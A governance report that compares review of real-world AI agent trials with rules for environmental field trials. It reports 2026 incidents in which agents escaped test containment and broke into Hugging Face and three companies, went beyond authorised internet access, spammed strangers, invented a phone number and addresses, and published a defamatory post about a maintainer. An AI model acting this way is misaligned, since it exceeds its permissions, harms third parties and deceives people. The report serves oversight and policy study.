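# Overseeing real-world tests of deployed AI systems, compared with environmental field trials

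## What it means to test a deployed AI system in the open

An open-environment trial is an experiment that runs an AI system where it can affect people, organisations or computer systems outside the experimenter's control. Examples include a university group letting an AI program publish an app in a public store and a company trying a new version of its chatbot on some of its customers. The people affected often have not agreed to take part. Whoever decides whether to approve such a trial is in roughly the same position as an official ruling on an environmental field trial, which is an outdoor experiment that releases a substance or organism, or otherwise alters the environment, to learn what happens. This report compares the two because rules for outdoor experiments are older than AI agents.

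### Models, agents and sandboxes

An AI model is a computer program that processes inputs to do things like predict, classify or write. An AI system is one or more models joined to other parts, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks harmful text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. An overseer needs the distinction because some of a product's safeguards sit outside the model, so a tester can switch off a filter without changing the model.

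An AI agent is an AI model that can act over many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or an email account. A person sets the goal in ordinary language, and software around the model, called scaffolding, lets the agent plan, keep notes and use its tools. Agents already search the web, write software and buy things online.

Deploying a system means putting it into real use, whether or not it is sold. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses "internal deployment" for a system that only its developer can use, and notes that such a system may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers get. Here, "deployed AI system" covers both internal systems and those available to customers.

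An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a system can do, how it fails or what effects it might have. Developers can run one before or after deployment. Many evaluations take place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the system under test.

### Four kinds of open trial

Researchers sometimes test an already available AI system on real people or real sites. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. Apple's reviewers were therefore part of the experiment, so the researchers stopped their two rehearsals short of submission to avoid burdening Apple's queue, and gave Apple their findings four weeks before publishing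 them.

The term "open-world evaluation" only partly overlaps with "open-environment trial". It is defined by several features together, including how long and messy the task is and how closely people read the logs, so it covers some experiments that ran entirely in a sandbox. An overseer, however, is concerned with whether a test exposes outsiders.

A company may also try a change on some of its users. A shop might give one customer in twenty a new version of its support chatbot and compare their complaints with those of other customers. Developers routinely track how their systems perform in use and update them based on the results, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The customers have a relationship with the company, but if the product is an agent that writes emails, the people who receive them may not.

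Another kind is supervised testing before a product goes on sale, as when a company tries its delivery robot on a public street while an outside body watches. The European Union has sectoral Testing and Experimentation Facilities for AI, which *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) lists among its references. EU law also defines testing in real-world conditions, and that definition matters for deciding which trials need review. A "regulatory sandbox" belongs here too. It is a scheme of supervised testing run by an authority and, despite its name, need not isolate the system being tested.

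Finally, a live-internet evaluation tests what an AI system can do with access to the real internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running one in July 2026 when some agents went beyond what it had authorised and approached real people, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Supervised testing and live-internet evaluations often involve systems that are not yet on sale. They belong with the other kinds of test because a stranger who gets a message from an agent is in the same position whether or not the agent is on sale.

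### When a closed test leaks

In all four kinds, someone decided to let the system interact with the outside world. A closed test in which the system reaches the outside world is different, because the experimenters meant to keep it isolated.

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating open trials and leaks as the same thing. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he sorts the incidents of summer 2026 by cause: OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected their tests to the internet, and AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. By this classification, AISI's test was an open trial that went beyond its terms, and the others were leaks.

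The leaks differ in who noticed them first. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI came forward about a week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic discovered its own incidents when it reviewed its test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April, about three months before the review. None of the three organisations had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them, Fortune (2026) reports.

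An overseer can attach conditions to an authorised trial, such as a list of whom the system may contact, a notice to those people, and a telephone number that someone answers. When a closed test leaks, none of these protections are in place, because nobody planned for a third party (a person or organisation that a trial can affect but that has not agreed to take part). So whoever approves a closed test also has to ask what happens to outsiders if containment fails. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends checking containment directly, by having outside evaluators instruct capable models to try to escape from the sandboxes that a developer actually uses. Martin thinks the failure common to all the incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests, and an overseer can require monitoring whether or not a test is supposed to be closed.

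### Why the 2026 incidents are not failure rates

These cases can't show how often AI products misbehave. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it says it never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), and it had deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test. One of the three models in Anthropic's incidents was also an internal research model. AISI had turned off the developers' filters, and it says the configurations it tested are not on sale. In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, the assigned task was itself an exercise in breaking into computers.

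Experts disagree about how much the incidents reveal about ordinary products. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, and she thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the events. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, puts more weight on the fact that agents from several developers took routes their operators had not authorised whenever those routes looked useful. He thinks this suggests a persistent tendency rather than a quirk of one company. Anthropic has called its own incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mostly in how people had set up the tests. This is the company's assessment of itself, though it is consistent with the misconfiguration it found.

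Hobbhahn's point is a good reason to watch agents do ordinary tasks, but it doesn't establish how often they overstep. To measure that, somebody would have to count oversteps in a known amount of ordinary work with the normal safeguards on, and these incidents come from different work under different settings.

### Why anyone tests in the open

Sandbox tests alone are not enough, because an AI system's performance before deployment does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap."

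Kapoor and colleagues explain that automatically graded tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. A task precise enough for a computer to grade is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so a model can score well without having the broader skill. An agent that has the skill may still fail because it hits a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out) or a limit on how often it may load a page. In a small open trial, a person can clear the obstacle and record that they did.

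A closed test also includes only what its designers thought to include. Apple's form had a field for a telephone number, and the agent made one up, although it had asked for help with other details earlier in the same run. Apple still approved the app, and the researchers found the invented number only when they read the logs. They could have built a mock form with a telephone field, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

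Other people's agents are even harder to simulate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists behaviour arising from many-step planning and from interactions between agents as difficult to anticipate before deployment. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural testing, goes further and argues that tests should now cover the agent together with its surroundings, rather than the model alone. If that is right, a test in a sandbox with simulated shops and customers is, strictly speaking, a test of a different system.

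Models can also increasingly tell tests from real use, which Bengio and colleagues say could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Testing in the open only partly solves this problem. Kapoor's team told their agent that it was being evaluated, partly because it is becoming impractical to hide this from a capable model. They argue that this does little harm to a test of ability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can publish one. The agent's awareness of the test is a bigger problem when testing whether it behaves well, which is often what an overseer wants to know.

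Open trials have weaknesses as evidence too. Kapoor and colleagues concede that they are hard to repeat, that the web changes between runs, and that a single success shows what is possible but is weak evidence of what usually happens. Anyone proposing an open trial therefore has to say which question can't be answered without real-world testing. A sandbox is enough to test whether an agent can fill in an order form, and it avoids making strangers read the agent's output.

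### Wide effects and effects that are hard to undo

An external effect is a change that a trial causes for third parties. Overseers have to examine two properties of these effects, and it helps to consider them separately.

An effect is wide if it reaches many people, even if each notices very little. Fortune reports that in one of the Anthropic incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and then broke into one company's application. The scan was wide, though probably slight for each target, while the break-in affected one company seriously.

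An effect is reversible only if it can be found, stopped and undone, and someone is obliged to bear the cost. When Anthropic published its account, it was still trying to reach one of the three affected organisations. An organisation that doesn't know about a problem can't start repairing it, however simple the repair. If nobody is obliged to pay, the affected third party has to either pay for the repair itself or live with the damage.

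An overseer cannot infer anything about one property from the other, as some simple cases show. The cases are hypothetical, except for the app and the published model.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few people affected | Researchers place one test app in a store and can withdraw it | An agent emails one patient's medical file to a stranger |
| Many people affected | A company shows a million users a new chatbot greeting for a day, then restores the old one | A developer publishes a model for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies |

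Limiting the size of a trial caps how many people it can reach but does nothing to prevent the single email with the medical file.

### An invented example: the purchasing agent

Suppose a firm wants to test an AI purchasing agent, already on sale, that looks for suppliers and writes to them. The firm proposes to run 200 copies on the open web for 30 days, and each copy may write to 50 real businesses a day. That allows up to 10,000 messages a day, or 300,000 over the trial.

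No single message is alarming, but if a person at each business spends two minutes reading one and deciding what to do, the invented trial uses up 10,000 hours of their time, about five years of full-time work for one employee. The daily limit also applies only to senders, so all 200 copies could find the same attractive supplier, which could then receive 200 messages a day, or 6,000 by the end of the month. The worry is realistic, since Kapoor and colleagues note that agents in AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, attempted to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

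The firm can't unsend the emails. It could send everyone an apology or a correction, but that would mean up to 300,000 more messages. If a business has turned away another customer because it expected an order from the agent, a correction won't bring that customer back.

An overseer who receives this invented proposal has to work through these steps:

1. Decide whether the trial needs review. A review threshold is the size or kind of trial at which stricter approval begins, and the overseer has to place 10,000 messages a day on one side of it.
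2. Assess the effects before anything runs: who could receive a message, what it could cost them, and which of those effects are reversible.
3. Settle who gives approval and on what terms, including whether the firm may approve its own trial.
4. Decide what the businesses should hear in advance, how they can refuse, and whether they get any say in the design.
5. Start small and watch. Staged scale-up means enlarging a trial in steps, each allowed only on the results of the one before. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed beforehand, that ends or suspends the trial.
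6. Afterwards, see that the firm tells the businesses it affected, repairs what it can, pays what it owes and publishes what it found.

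## The rules for environmental field trials, and how far AI trials resemble them

Governments were ruling on risky outdoor experiments decades before there were AI agents to test, so overseers of AI trials have precedents to draw on. But most of the environmental rules are not binding, and they were written for plankton, particles and modified crops, so it isn't clear that similar rules would suit software.

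### How the environmental rules arose

The rules for field trials began with genetically modified organisms. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to hold off on some experiments that joined DNA from different species, and the next year scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on laboratory safeguards. Outdoor releases raised a separate problem because organisms in a field can breed and spread. The European Community passed a directive on such releases in 1990 and replaced it in 2001 with Directive 2001/18/EC. Under that directive, anyone who wants to run a field trial of a modified organism must submit a risk assessment and wait for a national authority's written consent.

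The rules for ocean trials began as a reaction to a 2007 plan by a US company, Planktos, to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits. This was a plan for ocean fertilisation, which means adding iron or another nutrient to seawater so that plankton bloom, take up carbon dioxide and carry some of it down as they sink. In 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main UN treaty on protecting living things, asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation, except for small scientific studies in coastal waters.

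Two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention and the newer London Protocol, took a similar course. According to *Marine geoengineering*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization (the UN's shipping agency), the parties resolved in 2008 that only legitimate scientific research should go ahead. In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding which research is legitimate. Two years later a private venture put about 100 tonnes of iron compound into the Pacific off western Canada anyway. In 2013 the Protocol's parties adopted an amendment meant to make their policy legally binding.

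There is much less law on solar geoengineering. In 2010, the parties to the biodiversity convention extended their request to all climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, again exempting small studies. Academics wrote most of the other guidance. A British group drafted the Oxford Principles in 2009. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, published *Reflecting Sunlight* in 2021, and the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, issued an ethical framework in 2024.

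The table adds one newcomer, the High Seas Treaty, which covers waters beyond any country's control.

| Instrument | Year | Legal force | Main demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU directive on releasing modified organisms | 2001 | Binding on member states, which enforce it through national law | A risk assessment and an authority's consent before any release |
| Biodiversity convention's decision on ocean fertilisation | 2008 | Not binding | No fertilisation until the science and global controls are adequate, except small coastal studies |
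| London Convention and Protocol resolutions on ocean fertilisation | 2008, 2010 | Not binding in themselves, though they guide how states apply a binding treaty | Only legitimate research, after an assessment |
| Oxford Principles | 2009 | Voluntary | Regulation as a public good, public participation, open publication, independent assessment, and governance before deployment |
| Biodiversity convention's decision on geoengineering | 2010 | Not binding | No geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until the science justifies it, except small studies in a controlled setting |
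| London Protocol amendment | 2013 | Not in force | Permits for research on ocean fertilisation, and none for deployment |
| US National Academies' report | 2021 | Advice | A code of conduct, a public register of research, and permits and impact assessment for outdoor experiments |
| American Geophysical Union's framework | 2024 | Voluntary | Responsible research, climate justice, public participation, transparency and informed governance |
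| High Seas Treaty | 2023, in force since January 2026 | Binding on states that have ratified it | Environmental impact assessment of activities that could harm marine life |

### What binds whom

Only two instruments in the table, the EU directive and the High Seas Treaty, now create legal duties of their own. The biodiversity convention is a binding treaty, but its parties worded the two decisions as requests, and the United States has never joined it.

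The London Protocol amendment needs 37 of the Protocol's 55 parties to accept it. Dixon's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025) reports that nine had done so by November 2025, up from six a year earlier. At three a year, the remaining 28 acceptances would take more than nine years, so the amendment is almost certainly still not in force in late 2026. IMO's *LC 45 LP 18*, a summary of the parties' 2023 meeting, confirms that the 2008 and 2010 resolutions continue to apply until it is. Those resolutions have some effect because the Protocol's controls on dumping are binding. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), on marine carbon dioxide removal, explains that the parties agreed to treat commercial fertilisation as dumping, while research can fall outside that definition if it meets certain requirements.

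Even if it came into force, the amendment would restrict only the techniques on its list. States must refuse those techniques unless the listing allows a permit, and ocean fertilisation is the only entry, so a company that pours alkaline minerals into the sea wouldn't be covered. IMO's overview describes the reverse, a ban on all marine geoengineering except listed techniques. The parties want to add more techniques, but Dixon describes an unresolved debate over whether they can change the amendment before it comes into force. AI rules based on a list of tools or model types would probably have the same problems.

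The parties could adopt more guidance without waiting. At their meeting of 5 to 9 October 2026, they approved assessment frameworks for research on ocean fertilisation, on adding alkaline substances to seawater and on sinking plant matter, according to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026). Governments are to use them case by case to decide whether a project is legitimate research and whether its risks are acceptable. The parties acted by resolution, as MundoMaritimo's *OMI adopta marcos para evaluar las actividades de investigación en geoingeniería marina* notes, so the frameworks have the same standing as the earlier resolutions.

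The parties have been so busy in large part because of private companies. Many people running carbon-removal projects at sea hope to sell credits, and Dixon reports concern that they don't necessarily get permits or share what they learn. In their 2025 statement, published by IMO, the parties noted that private and commercial activities could have harmful effects, and some were particularly worried about developing countries and small island states. AI trials are similar in that the experimenter is usually a firm with a product to sell.

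The larger legal change came from the High Seas Treaty. According to The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?*, it took effect in January 2026 with 83 ratifications, and companies planning activities that could harm marine life must now carry out impact assessments that meet its standards. Hutchins (2026) reported in *100 countries in* that 100 countries had ratified it by September. The United States has signed but not ratified it. How the treaty fits with the dumping treaties is still unsettled, and the parties to the dumping treaties agreed in October to work on the question.

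The biodiversity convention's conference in Yerevan that month made decisions about modified organisms, covering risk assessment and synthetic biology, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

No treaty deals specifically with outdoor tests of solar geoengineering. Florida banned geoengineering by statute in 2025, but most places have only general environmental and aviation law. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) nonetheless argues that existing international law already weighs against using the technology at all. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) describes governance as lagging while states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. Both views can be right, because a legal principle can go unenforced for years.

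### The SPICE balloon

The clearest case of a dispute over a harmless field trial comes from Britain in 2011. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a university project funded by the government's research councils, was studying whether a balloon could hold up a hose long enough to carry particles into the upper atmosphere. The team first planned a smaller test that would have had no cooling effect. They would tether a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up the hose to see how the equipment behaved in the wind.

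Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, who were involved in the process, describe it in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). The lead research council asked an independent panel to judge the plan against five criteria before releasing the money for the test. The panel was satisfied that the test was safe and complied with the relevant regulations. It wanted more work on the other three criteria: explaining the project's purpose to those with an interest in it, thinking through later uses and their consequences, and finding out what the public and interested groups thought of those uses.

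The council postponed the test, and campaign groups called for its cancellation. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called it off for two main reasons. There were no agreed rules for geoengineering experiments, and people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar technology before the project began, which created a possible conflict of interest. The laboratory and computer work continued.

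No rule in the table prohibited SPICE, and an ordinary environmental assessment would have passed it, since people did not object to the water. They objected to the hose because it had an obvious further use and little was settled about who would control that use. The patent strengthened these objections by suggesting that somebody might profit.

The invented purchasing-agent trial has almost the opposite profile. Few people would be alarmed by what a better purchasing agent might lead to, since such agents are already on sale. The problem is the 300,000 messages. A panel that copied the SPICE criteria and spent most of its time on distant consequences would pay too little attention to them.

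### Technology as a social experiment

The case for treating AI trials and environmental trials alike draws on an older idea in the sociology and ethics of technology. In *Society as a Laboratory*, Krohn and Weyer (1994) argued that modern research and its risks had spread beyond the laboratory. Engineers can test a reactor's parts, but they learn how nuclear power behaves only when people build and run power stations. Similarly, researchers learn how a modified organism behaves in the environment only by releasing it. Society then serves as the test site, often without anybody saying so. Laboratory scientists can make mistakes with little harm to others, but that freedom is hard to defend when their mistakes harm people outside the laboratory.

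The philosopher Ibo van de Poel turned this diagnosis into a test of when such experiments are acceptable. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to readily assess its risks and benefits. He then gives sixteen conditions derived from the principles of medical research ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's choices and be fair. One condition is that there is no other reasonable way to get the knowledge. Others are that the experimenters can stop the experiment, that they contain the risks as far as is reasonable, and that they can reverse harm or else compensate for it. Van de Poel treats the conditions as considerations to weigh, so an experiment that fails one may still be acceptable, and two careful reviewers could reach different answers.

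Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the SPICE paper, has applied the idea to AI. *Machine Learning, Social Learning and the Governance of Self-driving Cars* (2018) discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla running its Autopilot software drove into a lorry. Tesla described Autopilot as being in public beta, meaning that customers were using it while the company was still refining it. The driver had accepted those terms without the agreement of other people on the road. Stilgoe complains that the industry concentrates on what the car learns from an accident and neglects what everyone else could learn if companies shared their data.

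Taken together with the environmental rules, this literature supports an argument with three premises:

1. Open-environment trials of AI have external effects on people who did not agree to take part.
2. Some of those effects are wide or hard to undo.
3. An outdoor trial with these features ought to pass a review before it starts.

If all three hold, AI trials with these features should also have to pass a review before they start. This conclusion leaves open who should do the review and how strict it should be.

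### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is usually true, but it is a weak argument for oversight by itself, because every business affects people who never agreed to it. A salesman who writes to a stranger doesn't need an ethics panel, and it would be odd to demand one because software drafted the letter. Krohn and Weyer provide a stronger argument: in an experiment, one party gains the knowledge while others carry part of the risk. That is a reason for the experimenter to owe those others something, though it can't be much for a single polite email.

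The invented firm will hold the address of every business its agents write to, whereas nobody can list everyone who lives under a cloud of particles. A warning or an apology is therefore much easier to deliver than in geoengineering, and the firm has less excuse for omitting it.

Premise 2 holds for only some AI trials, so the comparison with environmental field trials applies only to those. The London Protocol's definition of marine geoengineering covers interventions with the potential for harmful effects, "especially where those effects may be widespread, long-lasting or severe". In 2023 the parties found that all four techniques they were examining had the potential for harm on that scale, and that the effects were very uncertain. Many AI trials have far less potential for harm. By this argument, the researchers with the single app in Apple's store did not need anything like an environmental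 permit.

The effects of an AI agent are also harder to bound in advance than those of a geoengineering experiment. A geoengineering experimenter decides how much material to release, and the material follows physical laws. The SPICE team knew that 150 litres of water would stay 150 litres, and a scientist who releases a kilogram of dust can calculate an upper limit on its effects, even if its exact path is uncertain. An agent chooses its own route, so its operator knows the instruction and the permissions but can't list in advance the sites it will visit or the people it will contact, as the AI Security Institute found in July. The operator is therefore partly uncertain about what the agent will do, as well as how the world will respond.

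Modified organisms fall somewhere between the two. They multiply and move on their own, and a gene drive (a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows) is meant to spread beyond the release site. For this reason, the EU directive on modified organisms is probably a better model for AI agents than anything scientists have written about solar geoengineering. The analogy is still loose, because an agent can change its plan after reading a web page, which an organism such as a mosquito can't do.

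The agent is easier to stop. The invented firm could halt all 200 copies within minutes if somebody was watching, while nobody can call back a gene drive once it has spread. A working off switch is therefore worth more to the overseer of an AI trial, but a promise about the trial's size deserves less trust than the same promise about a balloon.

Premise 3 is the most open to dispute. The table shows that many official bodies and learned societies think review is warranted, but that lawmakers have made it compulsory only in some places. Agreement among experts is some evidence for the premise, but the experts could be wrong, or their reasons might apply to the climate and not to AI. Some people argue for each of these possibilities.

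### When the product is already in use

The first difficulty for premise 3 is that millions of people already use AI systems. If thousands of customers are already using the hypothetical purchasing agent, businesses are getting its emails whether or not the firm runs a trial, and two hundred more copies may be hard to notice. Solar geoengineering differs because nobody deliberately cools the planet at scale, so a field trial would be a first step.

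Reviewing trials but not product releases could discourage firms from finding out whether their products do harm. A firm that released an update to everybody and kept no records would face no review, while one that tried the update on a few customers and measured the results would. Such a system would match a common intuition. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from hospital care to self-driving cars. People often rated a randomised comparison of two policies as inappropriate even when they found it acceptable to impose either policy on everyone untested.

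I think the objection is a good argument against reviewing every A/B test, but it has less force in the purchasing case. An ordinary customer runs an agent to buy something, so a supplier who answers may get an order. The firm running the trial wants data. If its agents have no real budget, the supplier has no chance of a sale and spends its two minutes for the firm's benefit. The trial can also concentrate its load on a few suppliers. An overseer needs to know how much the trial adds to existing use and who bears the extra load, which can't be inferred from the product being on sale.

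Krohn and Weyer would presumably conclude instead that mass use is itself an experiment and deserves more scrutiny than it gets. They may be right, but someone reviewing a trial proposal has no power over the whole market.

### What a small trial might lead to

Opponents of small geoengineering experiments object to what the experiments may lead to, and seldom claim that the experiments themselves will hurt anyone. One of their arguments is the slippery slope, in which each test builds equipment, careers and commercial interests that make the next, larger test harder to refuse. Another is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when they expect to be protected from the consequences. Governments may cut emissions less now if they believe they can cool the planet later. IMO's overview lists both arguments among the concerns about marine geoengineering, and SPICE faced versions of both.

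The evidence on moral hazard is mixed at best. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) told some participants in a German experiment about injecting particles into the upper atmosphere, then gave them the chance to pay for carbon offsets. The paper's title gives the result: *Knowledge about Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation Efforts*. This is reassuring about individuals, but it is weaker evidence about how a finance minister or an oil company would behave, which is what the critics mostly worry about.

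The slippery-slope argument has lost most of its force for AI systems already on sale, because they have already been deployed. It still has some force for trials that give agents new powers, such as spending money without a person's approval, because a first month without problems could be used to justify a higher spending limit. Moral hazard may also have a counterpart, since a developer who expects an open trial to catch faults might do less work in the sandbox. This is a guess, and nobody appears to have measured it.

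A small AI trial can harm somebody directly, as with the misdirected medical file. A small geoengineering trial, such as a balloon test, is almost always physically safe, and the debate over such trials is about the future. That debate is therefore a poor guide for an overseer judging which small AI trials are harmless.

### Keith's objection to special rules

David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, helped to plan SCoPEx, a Harvard balloon experiment that ended without releasing any particles. He objects that special rules can stifle safe research. If an experiment puts less into the air than an ordinary airliner does, a separate layer of approval protects nobody and takes time that scientists could spend finding out whether the technology works. If the technology turns out to be worth having, the delay in learning about it also harms people.

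Keith and the legal scholar Edward Parson proposed in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (2013) that governments forbid very large interventions for now and allow very small experiments, with a numerical limit for each. Keith remains confident about the physical risks. In New York in September 2026, he said that 25 years of research had found "no showstoppers", according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). He was referring to modest cooling balanced between the two hemispheres, and he acknowledged legitimate concerns about governance. He thought the field most needed trusted assessment of the science it already has.

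One reply is that clear rules might have allowed SPICE's balloon to fly, since the absence of agreed rules was among Watson's reasons for giving up. Researchers who have passed a review that the public trusts can point to it when opponents object, rather than relying only on their own word. This works only if reviewers sometimes approve trials within a reasonable time.

Another reply is specific to AI. Keith's case depends on being able to show beforehand that an experiment is physically trivial, which can be calculated for a kilogram of dust. No equivalent calculation exists for an agent with a browser and an email account, and a low daily limit on messages doesn't determine what they will contain. The safe research Keith wants to protect certainly exists in AI, but somebody has to establish that a given trial is safe by examining what the agent can access and do.

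His warning about cost still applies, probably more to universities than to companies. A large developer can avoid the word "experiment" by calling its trial a product launch, while an academic group usually can't. If only trials labelled experiments need review, the main effect may be to leave open trials to the firms that sell the systems. Whether a trial needs review should therefore depend on what the system could do to third parties, whatever its operator calls the trial. Existing law helps only partly in the invented case. Many countries regulate unsolicited commercial email, but enforcement agencies generally act on complaints, and by then the agents could have written to thousands of businesses.

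## Deciding which trials need review

A firm can escape review by saying its activity is not a trial, or by keeping the trial just below the review threshold. An overseer needs a workable definition of a trial and a sensible threshold. Geoengineering researchers and lawyers have argued about both for over a decade.

### Sorting by purpose or by effect

An overseer can decide what needs review based on an activity's purpose, requiring review for research but not for ordinary use. Or it can decide based on possible effects, requiring review for any activity that could do enough harm, whatever its purpose.

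Parson and Keith argue that a trial's purpose should not decide whether it needs review. A rule that covered only research would restrict a tiny experiment but exempt a sewage outfall that disturbs the environment more, and it would give researchers a reason to call their work something else.

In *The Missing Pieces of Geoengineering Research Governance* (2016), the legal scholar Albert Lin describes two versions of the purpose test. Under the first, a regulator relies on the purpose that researchers declare, which works only if they are honest. Under the second, someone independent judges whether the work might reasonably advance a geoengineering technique. The public would probably trust the independent judgement more, but it would require screening a great many ordinary climate projects.

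The 2012 iron release off western Canada shows how badly declared purpose can work as a test of which trials need review. A Haida village paid for the project, and an American businessman, Russ George, carried it out, spreading 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 square kilometres of ocean. The Haida hoped the resulting plankton would feed their salmon. The project was also meant to create carbon credits, and Lin concludes from George's comments and history that he wanted to test whether fertilisation could store carbon. The release was therefore fishery restoration, a business venture and an experiment at once, and its backers could stress whichever purpose suited their audience.

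Parson and Keith thought the release had violated no international law. Lin describes its legality as contested and notes that the Canadian government opened an investigation. The iron would have had the same effect on the plankton and the neighbouring fisheries whatever the release was called.

Sorting by effect also has a weakness, as Lin points out, because a limit on each project does not account for the combined effects of many small projects, including their role in developing a technique that people may not want. He recommends combining the methods, so that a project would need oversight if its researchers declared a geoengineering purpose or if it fell within a list of specified activities.

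### Two cases from the open web

AI Village is a multi-agent project that belongs to the non-profit Sage. On 22 December 2025, its staff told ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could in a week, counting only acts that the recipient confirmed were welcome. According to the project's own record, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied telling them to stop.

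An AI model wrote most of that account, and the page warns that it may contain mistakes. But Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, provides independent support for part of it by reconstructing one email step by step from the project's logs. The recipient, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, had responded furiously in public. Willison also points to an earlier warning, when the project's agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors, and the agents had made up most of the addresses.

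Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, told the agents on 26 December to stop sending unsolicited email. He conceded that he should probably have done so sooner. The recipients had noticed the problem, and he acted after they complained.

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human contributor who understands the code. The agent then published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. He did not know who was running the agent, and no company could switch it off.

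The operator came forward anonymously about the middle of the month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the whole thing a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. Shambaugh believes him, but nobody can check this. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

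Sorting trials by purpose would have picked out AI Village, because Binksmith says openly that the project's purpose is to find out how well agents handle real tasks. It would probably have missed the matplotlib agent. Before the post appeared, its operator could have said that he was using free software to write code, as many people do, and nobody could have proved otherwise. His case also shows a limit of any approval scheme, since a reviewer can't question an operator nobody can identify.

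### What EU law counts as a real-world test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses both methods. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until a system goes on the market or into service, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Article 3(57) of the EU AI Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A company that only wants to know whether a new version sells more shoes could argue that its test falls outside this definition because it has a different aim.

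The Act then narrows the scope by a system's intended use, as a rough substitute for its effect. Article 60 requires developers to get an authority's approval for the testing plan, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems. In the 2024 text, these are systems for the uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. A developer who tries CV-ranking software on 40 real job applicants would normally need approval.

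Article 60 would not apply to the invented firm's 300,000 messages. It covers tests of listed uses before a system goes on sale, but buying supplies is not a listed use and the purchasing agent is already on sale. AI Village's emails and the matplotlib agent's contributions would also fall outside Article 60, because thanking people and writing chart software are not listed uses. Other laws, including data protection law, still apply.

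The list makes sense for the harm its drafters had in mind, a bad decision about somebody's job or loan. But knowing an agent's field of use does little to help an overseer predict how many strangers it will contact or what it might publish about them. An overseer who finds that Article 60 doesn't apply therefore still knows very little about whether the trial is safe.

### Objections to the word "experiment"

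A rule that singles out experiments may also reflect the aversion to them that Meyer and colleagues reported. They asked people to read a short story about a decision and rate the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Some read that everyone would get policy A, and some that everyone would get policy B. The rest read that the decision-maker would assign people to A or B at random to find out which worked better.

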